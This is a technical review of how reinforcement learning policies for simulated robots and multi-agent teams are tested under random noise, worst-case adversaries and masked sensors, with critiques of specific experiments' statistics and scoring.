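The more than sixty tasks come from eleven collections and include simple two-dimensional games, the MuJoCo robots, mazes, robot arms that push objects or work in a kitchen, dexterous hands, and a humanoid. One collection adds safety limits, for example on speed, and another divides a robot's body among a team of agents. The tasks differ greatly in size. Hopper has 11 observed numbers and 3 motors, whereas Gu and colleagues describe a humanoid task with 151 observed numbers and 51 motors. Not every task supports every disruptor.

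The tester can also set a disruptor to add random noise or to make the changes that do the most harm. One adversary the collection offers for this second setting is a language model. Environment disruptors can alter features of the robot, such as its leg length, or of its surroundings, such as the wind or the distance to a table. The tester can combine several disruptors or switch them on only in some episodes.

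Gu and colleagues call their two designs "in-training", where the disruptor acts in both training and testing, and "post-training", where it acts only in testing. They don't use these labels consistently. One plot labelled as a post-training attack on the reward shows policies trained with noisy rewards and tested without disturbance, the opposite of the definition.

The word "attack" is also misleading. The captions for the HalfCheetah results describe an adversary attacking states and actions, but according to the text the disturbance is zero-mean Gaussian noise. The noise was not chosen to harm the policy, so these results are not evidence about worst-case disturbances.

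### PPO on HalfCheetah

The HalfCheetah experiment used feed-forward PPO policies trained without noise. Gu and colleagues then added noise either to the observations or to the actions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* tabulates the returns:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on observations | Noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
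| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 (84% lower) | 3,790 (34% lower) |
| 0.15 | 616 (89% lower) | 3,072 (47% lower) |

In 1,000-step episodes, the robot earned an average reward of about 5.8 per step without noise and 0.9 with the milder observation noise, so it went from running to barely moving forward.

Gu and colleagues also trained policies with the noise, and report that performance fell especially quickly in policies trained without it. At least some of the 4,850 points lost at a standard deviation of 0.10 were therefore avoidable, but calculating how many would require knowing the best possible return.

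The table doesn't show whether HalfCheetah is more sensitive to noise in its observations than in its actions, because equal standard deviations don't make the two kinds of noise equally strong. Motor commands range from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.10 is a twentieth of that range. The observed angles and velocities have no common range to compare the noise with.

The policy also converts errors in its readings into errors in its actions. Suppose a policy controls a single motor with the linear rule a = k₁o₁ + k₂o₂ + …, where each k is the strength of its reaction to one reading. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the action has noise with standard deviation σ√(k₁² + k₂² + …). If the square root equals 4, observation noise of 0.10 has the same effect as action noise of 0.40. A neural network behaves roughly like this for small errors, so a policy that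 reacts strongly to its readings will look fragile under observation noise even if it tolerates action noise well.

In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, by contrast, noise in the actions did more harm than noise in the distance readings "at matched levels". However, the sensor noise was Gaussian, while the action noise replaced the chosen action with a random one at a given probability. A standard deviation of 0.05 is therefore not comparable to a probability of 5%, even though the numbers match.

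The two disturbances still differ in kind. A policy with noisy motors can observe where it ended up and correct the error at the next step, so the task remains an MDP with less predictable dynamics.

### An experiment in which training with noise hurt

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, found that policies trained with noise handled it worse than policies trained without it, contrary to what one would expect. They used safe-control-gym, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues introduced to test safe and robust control, and their main task was to balance a pole on a cart.

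Several kinds of agent trained without disturbances coped fairly well when independent noise was added to their observations only in testing. An error lasting two steps hardly affected them, even when it was very large, but a repeating sawtooth pattern soon brought their scores to zero.

Then they trained PPO for a million steps at each of several noise levels and tested every policy at several levels. They did the same with RAP, which trains an agent against a population of adversaries. Training with any observation noise reduced the return to nearly zero, and policies trained without noise did better at every level of test noise. When the noise was random pushes on the pole, training with strong noise helped slightly if the test noise was also strong. Training with action noise brought no clear benefit.

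In the tests with observation noise, the policies trained without noise did better than those trained with it, although both received equally poor readings. Missing information therefore cannot explain the collapse under observation noise. Better policies for the noisy task existed, but training with noise did not find them.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (2022), Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents may be unable to learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise at the same time. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since independent noise has no pattern to learn. They also tested whether the agents needed more training, and found that performance got worse with up to two million steps. But they tested this only for pushes on the pole, because only those had shown any sign of improvement. More training might still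 have helped with observation noise.

### How noise can stop an agent from learning

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, start from Glossop and colleagues' result and study what they call learning robustness, an algorithm's ability to learn a task at all from noisy samples. They reason that zero-mean noise should average out over a long training run, provided that every sample counts equally. It may not average out if the network loses plasticity, its ability to change in response to new data, because the early samples and the errors in them then have too much influence.

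The plasticity test adds random offsets to a network's current outputs and trains the network for a fixed number of steps to match the result. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that this training removes. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, plasticity is 0.8.

SAC agents trained for a million steps, with the noise present throughout, on three simulated tasks: a running two-legged walker, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. The experiments compared ordinary SAC with two remedies, used separately and together. One remedy resets all the networks to new random weights every 200,000 steps, after which the agent relearns from its stored experience. The other is layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range.

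Even mild observation noise badly impaired ordinary SAC on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. The remedies raised returns on both tasks, more so on the four-legged robot, but at the highest noise level (σ = 0.05) all four versions of the humanoid agent scored about the same. Resets alone did better overall than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise. The remedies changed how the agent learned without giving it extra information, so where they worked, part of the loss must have been avoidable.

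Across the three tasks combined, the relative advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as Bordne and Biedenkapp had predicted, but this finding depends on how they scaled the scores. At each noise level, they set a random agent's score to 0 and the best method's average to 1, so the scaled advantage can grow even when the difference in points does not. Suppose resets earn 800 points and ordinary SAC earns 700 without noise, and they earn 200 and 100 with noise. If a random agent earns nothing, the scaled gap grows from 0.125 to 0.5, although it is 100 points both times. Their justification for this scaling, that a gap of the same size matters more when every method scores low, is reasonable.

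Plasticity was only part of the explanation. On the four-legged robot, most runs that failed to beat a random agent had lost nearly all their plasticity. But on the two-legged walker, noise tended to leave the networks with more plasticity, and the remedies didn't help. The worst failures seem to come from errors in SAC's predictions of future reward, which can compound because SAC learns partly from its own predictions. Under the strongest observation noise, ordinary SAC's predictions for the four-legged robot grew enormously and training never recovered.

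Bordne and Biedenkapp say they confirm Glossop and colleagues' finding that noise does more harm in training than in testing alone. Their supporting results compare agents trained at different noise levels, so they show that noise makes learning much harder, but not how the same noise would affect a policy trained without it.

### Cases where training with noise helped

Rodić's experiment contradicts Glossop and colleagues' on a very similar task. He also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, and adding noise during training made the policy more robust. In a second task, driving on a motorway, an ordinary PPO policy fell from a return of about 30 to 10 at the highest test noise, while the policy trained with noise still earned more than 18. (The thesis gives the standard deviation of the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, so its exact strength is unclear.)

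The two pole experiments may disagree because their rewards differ, though the cause is unknown. In Rodić's CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, however unsteadily, whereas Glossop and colleagues' reward shrinks as the cart and pole move away from an exact target. An agent that can barely read its sensors still gets useful feedback from a less strict reward. The difference in actions may also matter, since Rodić's agent only chose between pushing left and right, while Glossop and colleagues' agent had to choose a force.

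Training with noise can make an agent perform worse on cleaner observations, even when it helps with noisy ones. *Image-based wavefront correction using model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that sharpen the image in an optical instrument. One trained on images with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and another on noisier images with a ratio of 10. The second agent did better in tests with ratios below 20 but worse with cleaner images, as one would expect if it had learned to rely less on its observations.

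By contrast, *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) unexpectedly found that policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall than policies trained with it. The training noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.1, while the test noise went up to 1, so even the noisiest training resembled only the tests with the least noise.

Robot builders nevertheless often train with noise, and some of their methods address the learning problems above:

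- In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only the drone's policy receives noisy readings. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, receives the true state. The drone doesn't need the critic in flight, so this gives the policy steadier guidance without assuming better sensors.
- *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) raises the noise gradually, so that the agent can learn the basic skills first. Glossop had suggested something similar, starting without disturbances and adding them later.
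- In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), a four-legged robot trained with heavy random variation, including errors in its readings of the ground's height. Versions without a record of past observations, or without a network that estimates the robot's state, failed to perform consistently.

Noise in training isn't always necessary. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that drone policies that act on state readings worked on real drones after training without sensor noise, but those that act on camera images still needed simulated noise.

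How noise enters training also seems to matter outside robotics. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained language-model agents with ambiguous instructions and faulty feedback from their tools. These agents did better in both noisy and clean tests than agents trained without such noise. Agents trained with noise but without the method's control over how it entered training did worse than those trained without noise.

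Some researchers add noise during training to improve learning and then test without it. Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with three algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. In all 15 combinations, training with some form of noise beat training without it, by up to 90%. In eight of them, disturbing the observations worked best, in several cases with uniform noise of only −0.001 to 0.001.

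But these are the best results out of many. Khraishi and Okhrati tested nine types of noise at six frequencies each, so there were at least 54 settings per combination. On Hopper, TD3 earned 2,935 without noise and 3,500 with the best setting. The five runs without noise had a standard deviation of 906, so their average has a standard error of about 400. If every setting had a standard error that large and no real effect, the best of 54 would still come out about 900 points too high by luck. Khraishi and Okhrati present the gains as initial evidence. A fair test would rerun each winning setting with new random seeds.

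### Scoring a test

The clean return belongs in every report of a noise test, because a fall means little without its starting point. The usual summary is the relative loss, the fall in return divided by the clean return. It can rank policies differently from the return itself:

| | Clean return | Return with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Policy B | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10% |

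Policy B loses a smaller share, but policy A is the better choice for a robot with noisy sensors. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* gives a real example, comparing image-based agents on a simulated robot whose colours and lighting change after training. The return of an algorithm called DrQ fell from about 434 to 204, a loss of 53%. Its successor, DrQ-v2, fell from 830 to 236, a loss of 72%, but still had the higher return.

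Relative loss also depends on where the reward scale starts. If a robot earns 1,000 just by standing still, it makes sense to count only the return above that. Policy A's relative loss is then 50% and policy B's is 20%. The ratio is almost meaningless when the clean return is close to zero.

Glossop and colleagues averaged the reward over the steps in each episode, and Glossop noticed that this sometimes favoured agents that failed quickly. Suppose one policy balances the pole for all 250 steps and earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 150. Another policy that earns 0.9 per step but drops the pole after 20 steps would have a higher average, even though its total is only 18.

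Testing at a single noise level can also mislead, so it is better to plot the return over a range of levels. On CartPole, Rodić's recurrent PPO policy started about 229 points below the ordinary one. It stayed behind up to a noise level of 0.3 but was 121 points ahead at 0.4 and 132 ahead at 0.5, so which policy is better depends on how noisy the sensors will be.

Rodić summarises each curve by the area under it, divided by the area the policy would have if it kept its clean return at every level. Recurrent PPO scored highest by this measure on CartPole, even though the ordinary policy earned more at four of the six noise levels, including zero. The measure has the same weakness as relative loss, and it also depends on the highest noise level tested.

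Finally, a tester needs to know how much of a difference is due to chance. Running one trained policy for 100 episodes measures that policy well, but training again with a different random seed may produce a much better or worse one. The number of training runs therefore matters most when comparing algorithms. If the returns of separate runs have a standard deviation of 650, close to what Khraishi and Okhrati found for PPO on HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is about ±1,600 with three runs, ±800 with five and ±460 with ten.

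Gu and colleagues used three runs for their single-agent tests. The drop from 5,751 to 901 is too large to be chance. In the same set of experiments, PPO policies trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise earned 6,812 and 6,351, which is 18% and 10% more than the policy trained without noise. These smaller differences could easily be variation between training runs.

Comparing two policies on the same starting conditions reduces the effect of chance, because conditions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* compared its filtered controller with the one trained with TD3 on the same eight starting conditions. The filtered controller's cost was higher by 2.99 on average, with a 95% interval from −1.09 to 7.08. The paper had decided in advance to accept any difference below 7.19, a tenth of the TD3 controller's cost. The whole interval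 lies below that limit, which supports the conclusion that the filtered controller was not materially worse. The lack of a significant difference would not have been enough to support it, because a small experiment can easily miss a large difference.

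## Random disturbance and worst-case disturbance

Adding random noise shows how well a policy performs under typical errors of a given size. A worst-case disturbance is the change, within a size limit, that lowers the policy's return the most. Random draws almost never come close to it, so a policy can perform well under random noise and fail completely under a worst-case disturbance.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

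Suppose a policy sets a motor command by adding up d readings with equal weight, and a disturbance raises or lowers each reading by ε. If the signs are random, the total error has variance dε², so the command typically shifts by about ε√d. If all the signs are the same, it shifts by εd, which is √d times as much. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings, an ε of 0.1 shifts the command by about 0.41 with random signs and by 1.7 with matching signs, about four times as much. Random signs all raise the command on average only once in 131,072 steps, or about once in 131 1,000-step episodes.

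The ratio also depends on the policy's weights and the type of random noise. If the policy multiplies reading i by kᵢ, the ratio is Σ|kᵢ| / √(Σkᵢ²). This equals √d for weights of equal size and approaches 1 as the policy relies more on a single reading. For uniform noise between −ε and ε, whose standard deviation is only ε/√3, the ratio for 17 equal weights is 7.1.

The gap widens if errors add up over time, as pushes add to a cart's velocity. Over 25 steps, the ratio of four grows to about 21 unless the policy corrects the errors as they accumulate. A chosen disturbance can also be timed to hit when a robot is about to fall.

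Research on classifiers found the same effect earlier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers adversaries that can use only a random subset of the possible directions. An adversary limited to 1% of them needs a change about ten times as large as the worst-case change, however many inputs there are.

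### Disturbance budgets

A worst-case test needs a limit on the disturbance, because an adversary that could replace the observation with anything would make the observation useless. This limit, called the disturbance budget, is the largest change to an observation that the test allows. Tests on simulated robots usually apply the budget to each reading separately, so that none may change by more than ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this limit to normalised readings, so a budget of 0.15 allows an error of up to 15% of each reading's normal spread.

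Even normalised readings are not equally important. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, added a constant offset to one reading at a time for a PPO policy on Hopper, whose clean return was 3,548. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the return at 3,584, while the same offset in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. Which reading mattered most also depended on the size of the offset. At 0.2 and 0.3, offsetting the torso's height did the most damage.

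In the alternative method, the tester first chooses β, the largest acceptable fall in discounted return. The method then searches for the largest set of errors in which even the worst reduces the return by no more than β. Each reading has its own error limit, which changes with the state and is narrower for readings that strongly affect the policy. An exact solution is impractical, so the method approximates the policy's response and penalises large changes in its actions.

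This kept the loss moderately under control in the experiments, but the proven guarantee is very weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the penalty used for PPO on Hopper, the bound on how far the loss can exceed β is more than three million times the square of the largest advantage (how much an action's expected return differs from the policy's average).

These tailored budgets help find a policy's weak spots. They are less suitable for comparing returns, because each policy's budget is designed to lower its return by about β. A tester would have to compare budget sizes instead.

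### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial Markov decision process (MDP) extends an ordinary MDP with an adversary that changes what the agent observes. In each true state s, the adversary picks a false observation ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s.

If the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A best adversary therefore exists, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

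If the adversary's rule is fixed instead, the agent faces a POMDP, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The same holds for fixed noise or a fixed mask, since the result doesn't depend on whether the rule was designed to do harm. In a small grid world, an adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states recovered almost the full reward, but it was designed for that one adversary, and a new adversary could look for weaknesses in it.

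The worst case doesn't reduce to a single POMDP because the adversary chooses its rule after seeing the policy, so changing the policy can also change p(o | s). Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns a reward of 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and everything else earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. The table gives the worst-case value of four memoryless policies from each starting state.

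| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is perfect without an adversary but earns no reward with one, because the adversary can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. The random policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect it.

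Unlike an ordinary MDP, this example has no memoryless policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay regardless of what it observes, because the adversary would show it any observation that might make it move. But that policy earns nothing from state 1, where the random policy earns 50.

This result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. If the three starting states are equally likely, a tester can still rank the policies by their average value, and always staying (67) beats choosing at random (50). An agent that sees and remembers its rewards can also avoid the conflict. It could stay once, move once if staying earned nothing, and stay from then on. This policy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, whatever the adversary shows.

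Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the worst-case loss, proportional to the largest change that an allowed false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant of proportionality is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward. So the limit is informative only if the action probabilities change by about 1% or less. Its practical use is to justify penalising such changes during training.

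### Random and chosen noise on the simulated robots

The 2020 experiments included random noise as a baseline alongside several methods for choosing a harmful observation. The 2021 paper added a stronger method, an adversary trained with PPO to minimise the policy's return. This adversary only has to run the policy and needs no access to its internals. The table compares uniform random noise with the learned adversary, under the same budget, for ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes.

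| Robot | Budget | Clean return | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 (34% lower) | 636 (80% lower) |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 (33% lower) | 1,086 (76% lower) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 (23% lower) | −660 (109% lower) |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 (7% lower) | −872 (115% lower) |

Ant looks the most robust of the four under random noise but has the largest relative loss under the learned adversary. The negative returns mean that Ant and HalfCheetah ran backwards. The gap between the two tests was widest on Ant, which had 111 readings in this version. That fits the linear calculation, although the calculation predicts errors in an action rather than lost return, and a robot that has already fallen can lose little more return however large the errors are.

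Planning ahead made the disturbance much more harmful. An adversary that learned from whole episodes reduced HalfCheetah's score to −660 points, while a simpler method that picks whichever false observation changes the current action most left it with 1,836. Deliberately chosen noise isn't always more harmful than random noise, though. A method that relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward left HalfCheetah with 5,761 points, slightly more than random noise did.

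Even the random baseline needs a full description. The two papers appear to use the same Hopper policy, with the same clean return and budget, but its return under random noise was 2,915 in the first and 2,101 in the second. That difference is too large to be chance with 50 episodes each, so the noise probably differed.

Much of the loss under the learned adversary was avoidable. In the 2021 paper, a recurrent HalfCheetah policy trained against an adversary that kept learning alongside it, with an added penalty for reacting strongly to small changes, had a clean return of 6,157 and a return of 4,806 under the most harmful attack found. Memory alone gave no protection, since a recurrent policy trained without an adversary fell from 5,609 to −886 under attack. The choice of training adversary also matters. In the 2020 experiments, training Hopper with a weaker attack at half of the steps reduced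 its clean return to 174.

Random noise is still a standard baseline. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares chosen disturbances with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε in tests on teams of agents. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison for single agents that have to keep a safety cost low. Its attack raised the cost higher than every random baseline with the same access did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In the other three, some form of random noise did at least as much harm.

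In a driving task, the attack also did damage that a tester who looked only at the return would have missed. At the largest budget, it raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

### A language model that chooses the noise

Gu and colleagues tested Robust-Gymnasium's language-model adversary by having it choose noise to disturb the observations of PPO on Ant. They instructed the language model to keep the noise between 0.2 and 0.8. For comparison, they drew noise uniformly from the same range, which gives it the large offset described earlier. Performance fell further with the language model's noise than with the uniform noise, and further when the language model intervened every 100 steps than every 500.

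Their example prompt gives the model the current reward, the previous reward and the observation, with instructions to add noise if the reward has risen and to "slightly revise" the values. The prompt doesn't name the robot, explain what the numbers mean or describe the policy, so the model must guess which changes will do harm. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' adversary, the model doesn't train on the results of earlier attempts.

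The comparison does not fairly test whether the model chose well, because noise in the same range can differ in strength. Uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 has a typical size (root mean square) of 0.53. A model that always added 0.8 would disturb the readings about 1.5 times as strongly without using any information about the robot. The example code also passes the model's reply straight to the agent without checking that the changes stay within the range, so a single misplaced or badly copied number could do more damage than any permitted noise.

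The timing also differs, because the prompt specifies adding noise after the reward has risen, while uniform noise is added regardless of the reward. With three training runs per setting, chance may also explain some of the gap.

A better control would replay the language model's changes in shuffled order, applying each one to a random reading at a random disturbed step. This would preserve the sizes of the changes but remove the model's choice of which reading to change and when. If the original order still did more harm, those choices would have exploited some weakness in the robot. The existing experiment shows that the language model's noise was more harmful than uniform noise, but it doesn't show why or estimate the worst case.

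### Hiding the reading that matters most

An adversary can also remove readings instead of changing them, which Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) call adversarial missingness in *ADMISSABLE*. The adversary may hide up to k of the d readings, the same ones at every step. This budget limits how many readings are affected, but not how much each one changes. The adversary picks the set that gives the policy the lowest return, and robust training looks for the policy with the highest return under that choice. Stahlhofen and colleagues argue that an attacker who disables a few important sensors may be a more realistic threat to a robot than one who slightly alters them all.

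The experiments allow only one hidden reading, so the tester can easily find the worst case by hiding each reading in turn and taking the lowest average return. Hopper needs 11 such tests, Walker 17 and Ant 105. With two hidden readings, Ant would need 5,460.

Researchers trained SAC agents with one reading hidden in each training episode. They replaced the reading with a zero and gave the agent a mask indicator showing which one was missing. In the baseline, every reading was equally likely to be hidden. In the adversarial version, they measured the agent's return with each reading hidden in turn, repeating this every 5,000 steps, and then hid readings with probability roughly inversely proportional to that return. For example, if the returns without three readings were 500, 1,000 and 2,000, the adversary would hide them in about 57%, 29% and 14% of episodes.

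The random choice is meant to stop the agent from forgetting how to manage without the other readings, but it can fail when a return is zero or negative. The method treats such a return as zero and adds only a tiny constant before dividing, so it would choose the corresponding reading in almost every episode until the next update.

Over five runs, adversarial training gave a better worst-case return on all three robots. The advantage grew with the number of readings. On Ant, the agents trained with random masks did extremely badly without their most important reading. Stahlhofen and colleagues suggest that random masks leave an agent too dependent on a few readings, and that this dependence matters more when there are many readings.

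A simpler explanation may be that Ant gets too little training with each reading hidden. Random masking hides any given reading in 9% of Hopper's training episodes but in fewer than 1% of Ant's. Of Ant's 105 readings, 78 are contact forces, so about three quarters of its training episodes hide one of those. A baseline that hid each position and velocity more often might close much of the gap without an adversary.

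The lowest of many noisy averages also tends to be too low, and this bias is larger with 105 readings than with 11. The tester could correct it by running new episodes with the reading that came out worst. The bias affects both training methods, so it doesn't explain the whole difference between them. The results cover only the worst case, so they don't show whether adversarial training lowered the clean return. Testing each reading on Ant for one full-length episode also takes 105,000 steps, 21 times the 5,000 training steps between updates.

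The experiment makes a strong case against reporting only an average. Suppose an Ant policy earns 4,000 points when any one of 104 readings is masked, but zero when the 105th is masked. Its average over all 105 masks is 3,962, less than 1% below 4,000.

### Which test matters

The argument for random tests is that sensors fail independently of the policy. Gu and colleagues include random noise because it is everywhere in sensors and mechanical hardware. Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary has access to the true state and adjusts all the readings together at every step, which a worn sensor does not do. If the tester knows how often each fault occurs, a random test with those frequencies estimates the loss that users will experience.

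Training a policy for the worst case can also make it perform worse in normal use. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues' penalty for reacting to small changes cut the clean return from 7,117 to 3,632, although the policy's return under the learned adversary was still 3,028.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, found a similar drawback in another defence. Their agent tracks the set of true states consistent with its past observations and actions, and picks the action whose lowest value over that set is highest. Most of the protection under attack came from using this rule at test time. In a small grid world with no attacker, however, the agent was too cautious because it could rarely narrow the set to a single state.

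The argument for worst-case tests is that rare or deliberate failures do the most harm. Some attackers choose their disturbances, and with enough robots, even random faults eventually include the most harmful one. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1% chance per year of losing one of 105 sensors, all equally likely. About one robot a year will then lose the sensor it cannot work without. That robot could injure someone even if the policy performs well on average across the other failures.

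Testers have little reason to choose between random and worst-case tests for missing sensors. Hiding each reading in turn gives both the average and the minimum performance from the same episodes, and testers can weight the results by how often each sensor fails. The choice is harder when every reading has small errors. In that case, a learned adversary mainly represents someone who can alter the data before it reaches the policy. Persistent noise or a constant offset is a more plausible hard test for ordinary sensor faults.

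A true worst-case result would also cover every disturbance within the budget, including offsets and persistent noise that nobody thought to test. But an adversary may fail to harm a policy because its search was poor, and only a proof can rule out a stronger adversary. So far, such proofs mostly concern single actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the Pong games they tested, no allowed change to the pixels would alter any action of an agent trained with their penalty. In Road Runner, the proof covered 47.5% of the actions. They consider a similar guarantee for the return impossible in most tasks, because a changed action affects later states and rewards in ways too complex to bound.

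## Disturbing the observations of some agents in a team

Testing a team of agents, unlike testing a single policy, requires choosing whose observations to disturb. Disturbing one agent's observations can also harm agents whose own observations are accurate.

### Separate observations, shared reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act together for a shared reward. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It has a single hidden state, and each agent i receives its own observation oᵢ and chooses its own action aᵢ. The joint action (a₁, …, a_N) determines the next state and the shared reward.

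Suppose that two motors push the cart, each controlled by its own policy. One policy receives the cart's position and the other receives its velocity. A single agent with both sensors would observe the full state, but neither policy can use the other's observation. The first can estimate velocity from two positions, but it has no measurement of how hard the other motor has been pushing. The second cannot determine where the cart started.

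This division makes planning much harder. Zhou and Liu (2023) note in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which rules out any efficient general method. Learning algorithms avoid part of the difficulty with centralised training and decentralised execution, using information about the whole team during training but having each agent act on its own observations afterwards (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023, in the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

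QMIX, one of these algorithms, gives each agent a network that estimates the value Qᵢ of its possible actions. During training, a second network mixes these into an estimate for the team, Q_team, under the condition that

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's value, so each agent can pick the action with its own highest value. VDN, an older algorithm, adds the agents' values together. MAPPO extends PPO with a critic that receives information about the whole team during training, while IPPO trains each agent separately with PPO.

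Adding random noise from a fixed distribution to some agents' observations, or applying a fixed mask to them, changes only how those observations depend on the hidden state. The result is another Dec-POMDP, just as disturbing a single agent's observations produces a POMDP.

### Agent scope

The agent scope of a test is the set of team members whose observations the tester disturbs, which can be one, several or all of them. A full description also includes how the tester chose them, whether the set changes during an episode, and whether the disturbance budget applies to each agent or to the whole team.

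Two tests can disturb a team by the same total amount and still give opposite results. Suppose that an agent with its observation always acts correctly, and one without it acts correctly half the time. In the first test, one of five agents never receives an observation. In the second, each of the five misses a random fifth of its observations. Both tests remove a fifth of the team's observations, but the chance of success at a given step depends on what the task requires:

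| The step succeeds if | One agent always blind | Every agent blind a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents act correctly | 50% | 59% |
| At least four act correctly | 100% | 92% |
| The leader acts correctly | 50% if the leader is blind, otherwise 100% | 90% |

When a team needs every agent, concentrating the loss of observations on one agent does more harm than spreading it across the team, but it does less harm when the team can manage without one. In the last row, the harm depends on which agent the tester picks.

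A test can limit the total noise variance across the team or the noise on each agent. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of four agents has the same total variance as noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on one. If the test allows 0.1 per agent, disturbing more agents also adds more noise, so a larger drop in return is weak evidence of whether the team copes better with concentrated or widespread errors.

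Changing the disturbed agent during an episode can also weaken a test. If the tester picks one of eight agents at random at every step, each agent receives disturbed observations at an eighth of the steps, and each disturbance lasts an average of 1.1 steps. A policy with memory can often compensate by using earlier observations. A broken sensor, however, keeps affecting the same agent. Results for one scope may not hold for another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies robust to action noise on all agents may fail under observation noise on one.

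### How the harm reaches the other agents

Suppose the first motor's position reading has an offset, so the motor pushes the cart past the mark and directly lowers the shared reward. The second motor then correctly reads a speed that it rarely met in training, because the two motors learned together and the first one used to brake in time. An agent can thus fail even with perfect observations because a teammate's mistake has led it into an unfamiliar state.

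*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes a related weakness in the networks that estimate a team's reward. Training assumes that every agent picks its best action, so the estimates become inaccurate when one agent misbehaves.

Errors in one agent's observations can also reach its teammates through messages. Some teams learn what to tell each other and when, and a message based on a false observation passes the error on even if the sender does nothing wrong. If five agents average their estimates of a target's position, a 5 cm error in one estimate shifts the average by 1 cm, so averaging greatly improves the estimate of the agent with the bad sensor but makes the other four slightly worse. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* finds that mainstream communication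 methods rarely account for noise or attacks.

Communication also affects how much of the loss is unavoidable. When the first motor's sensor fails completely, the motor has to act without a reading unless the second motor can send it messages. The second motor could send its velocity, and the first could keep track of the position by adding those velocities to its last good reading. The best possible return under the same fault is therefore higher for a team that can communicate, so a tester comparing two teams needs to check whether both can.

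### Disturbing half of a robot

Gu and colleagues tested MAPPO and IPPO on a version of HalfCheetah whose six motors are divided between two agents. They added noise to both agents' observations, actions or rewards during training and testing, with five random seeds per setting. Performance fell for both algorithms. In a further experiment, MAPPO's performance fell less when the disturbance was partial, and they conclude that partial attacks are less harmful than full ones.

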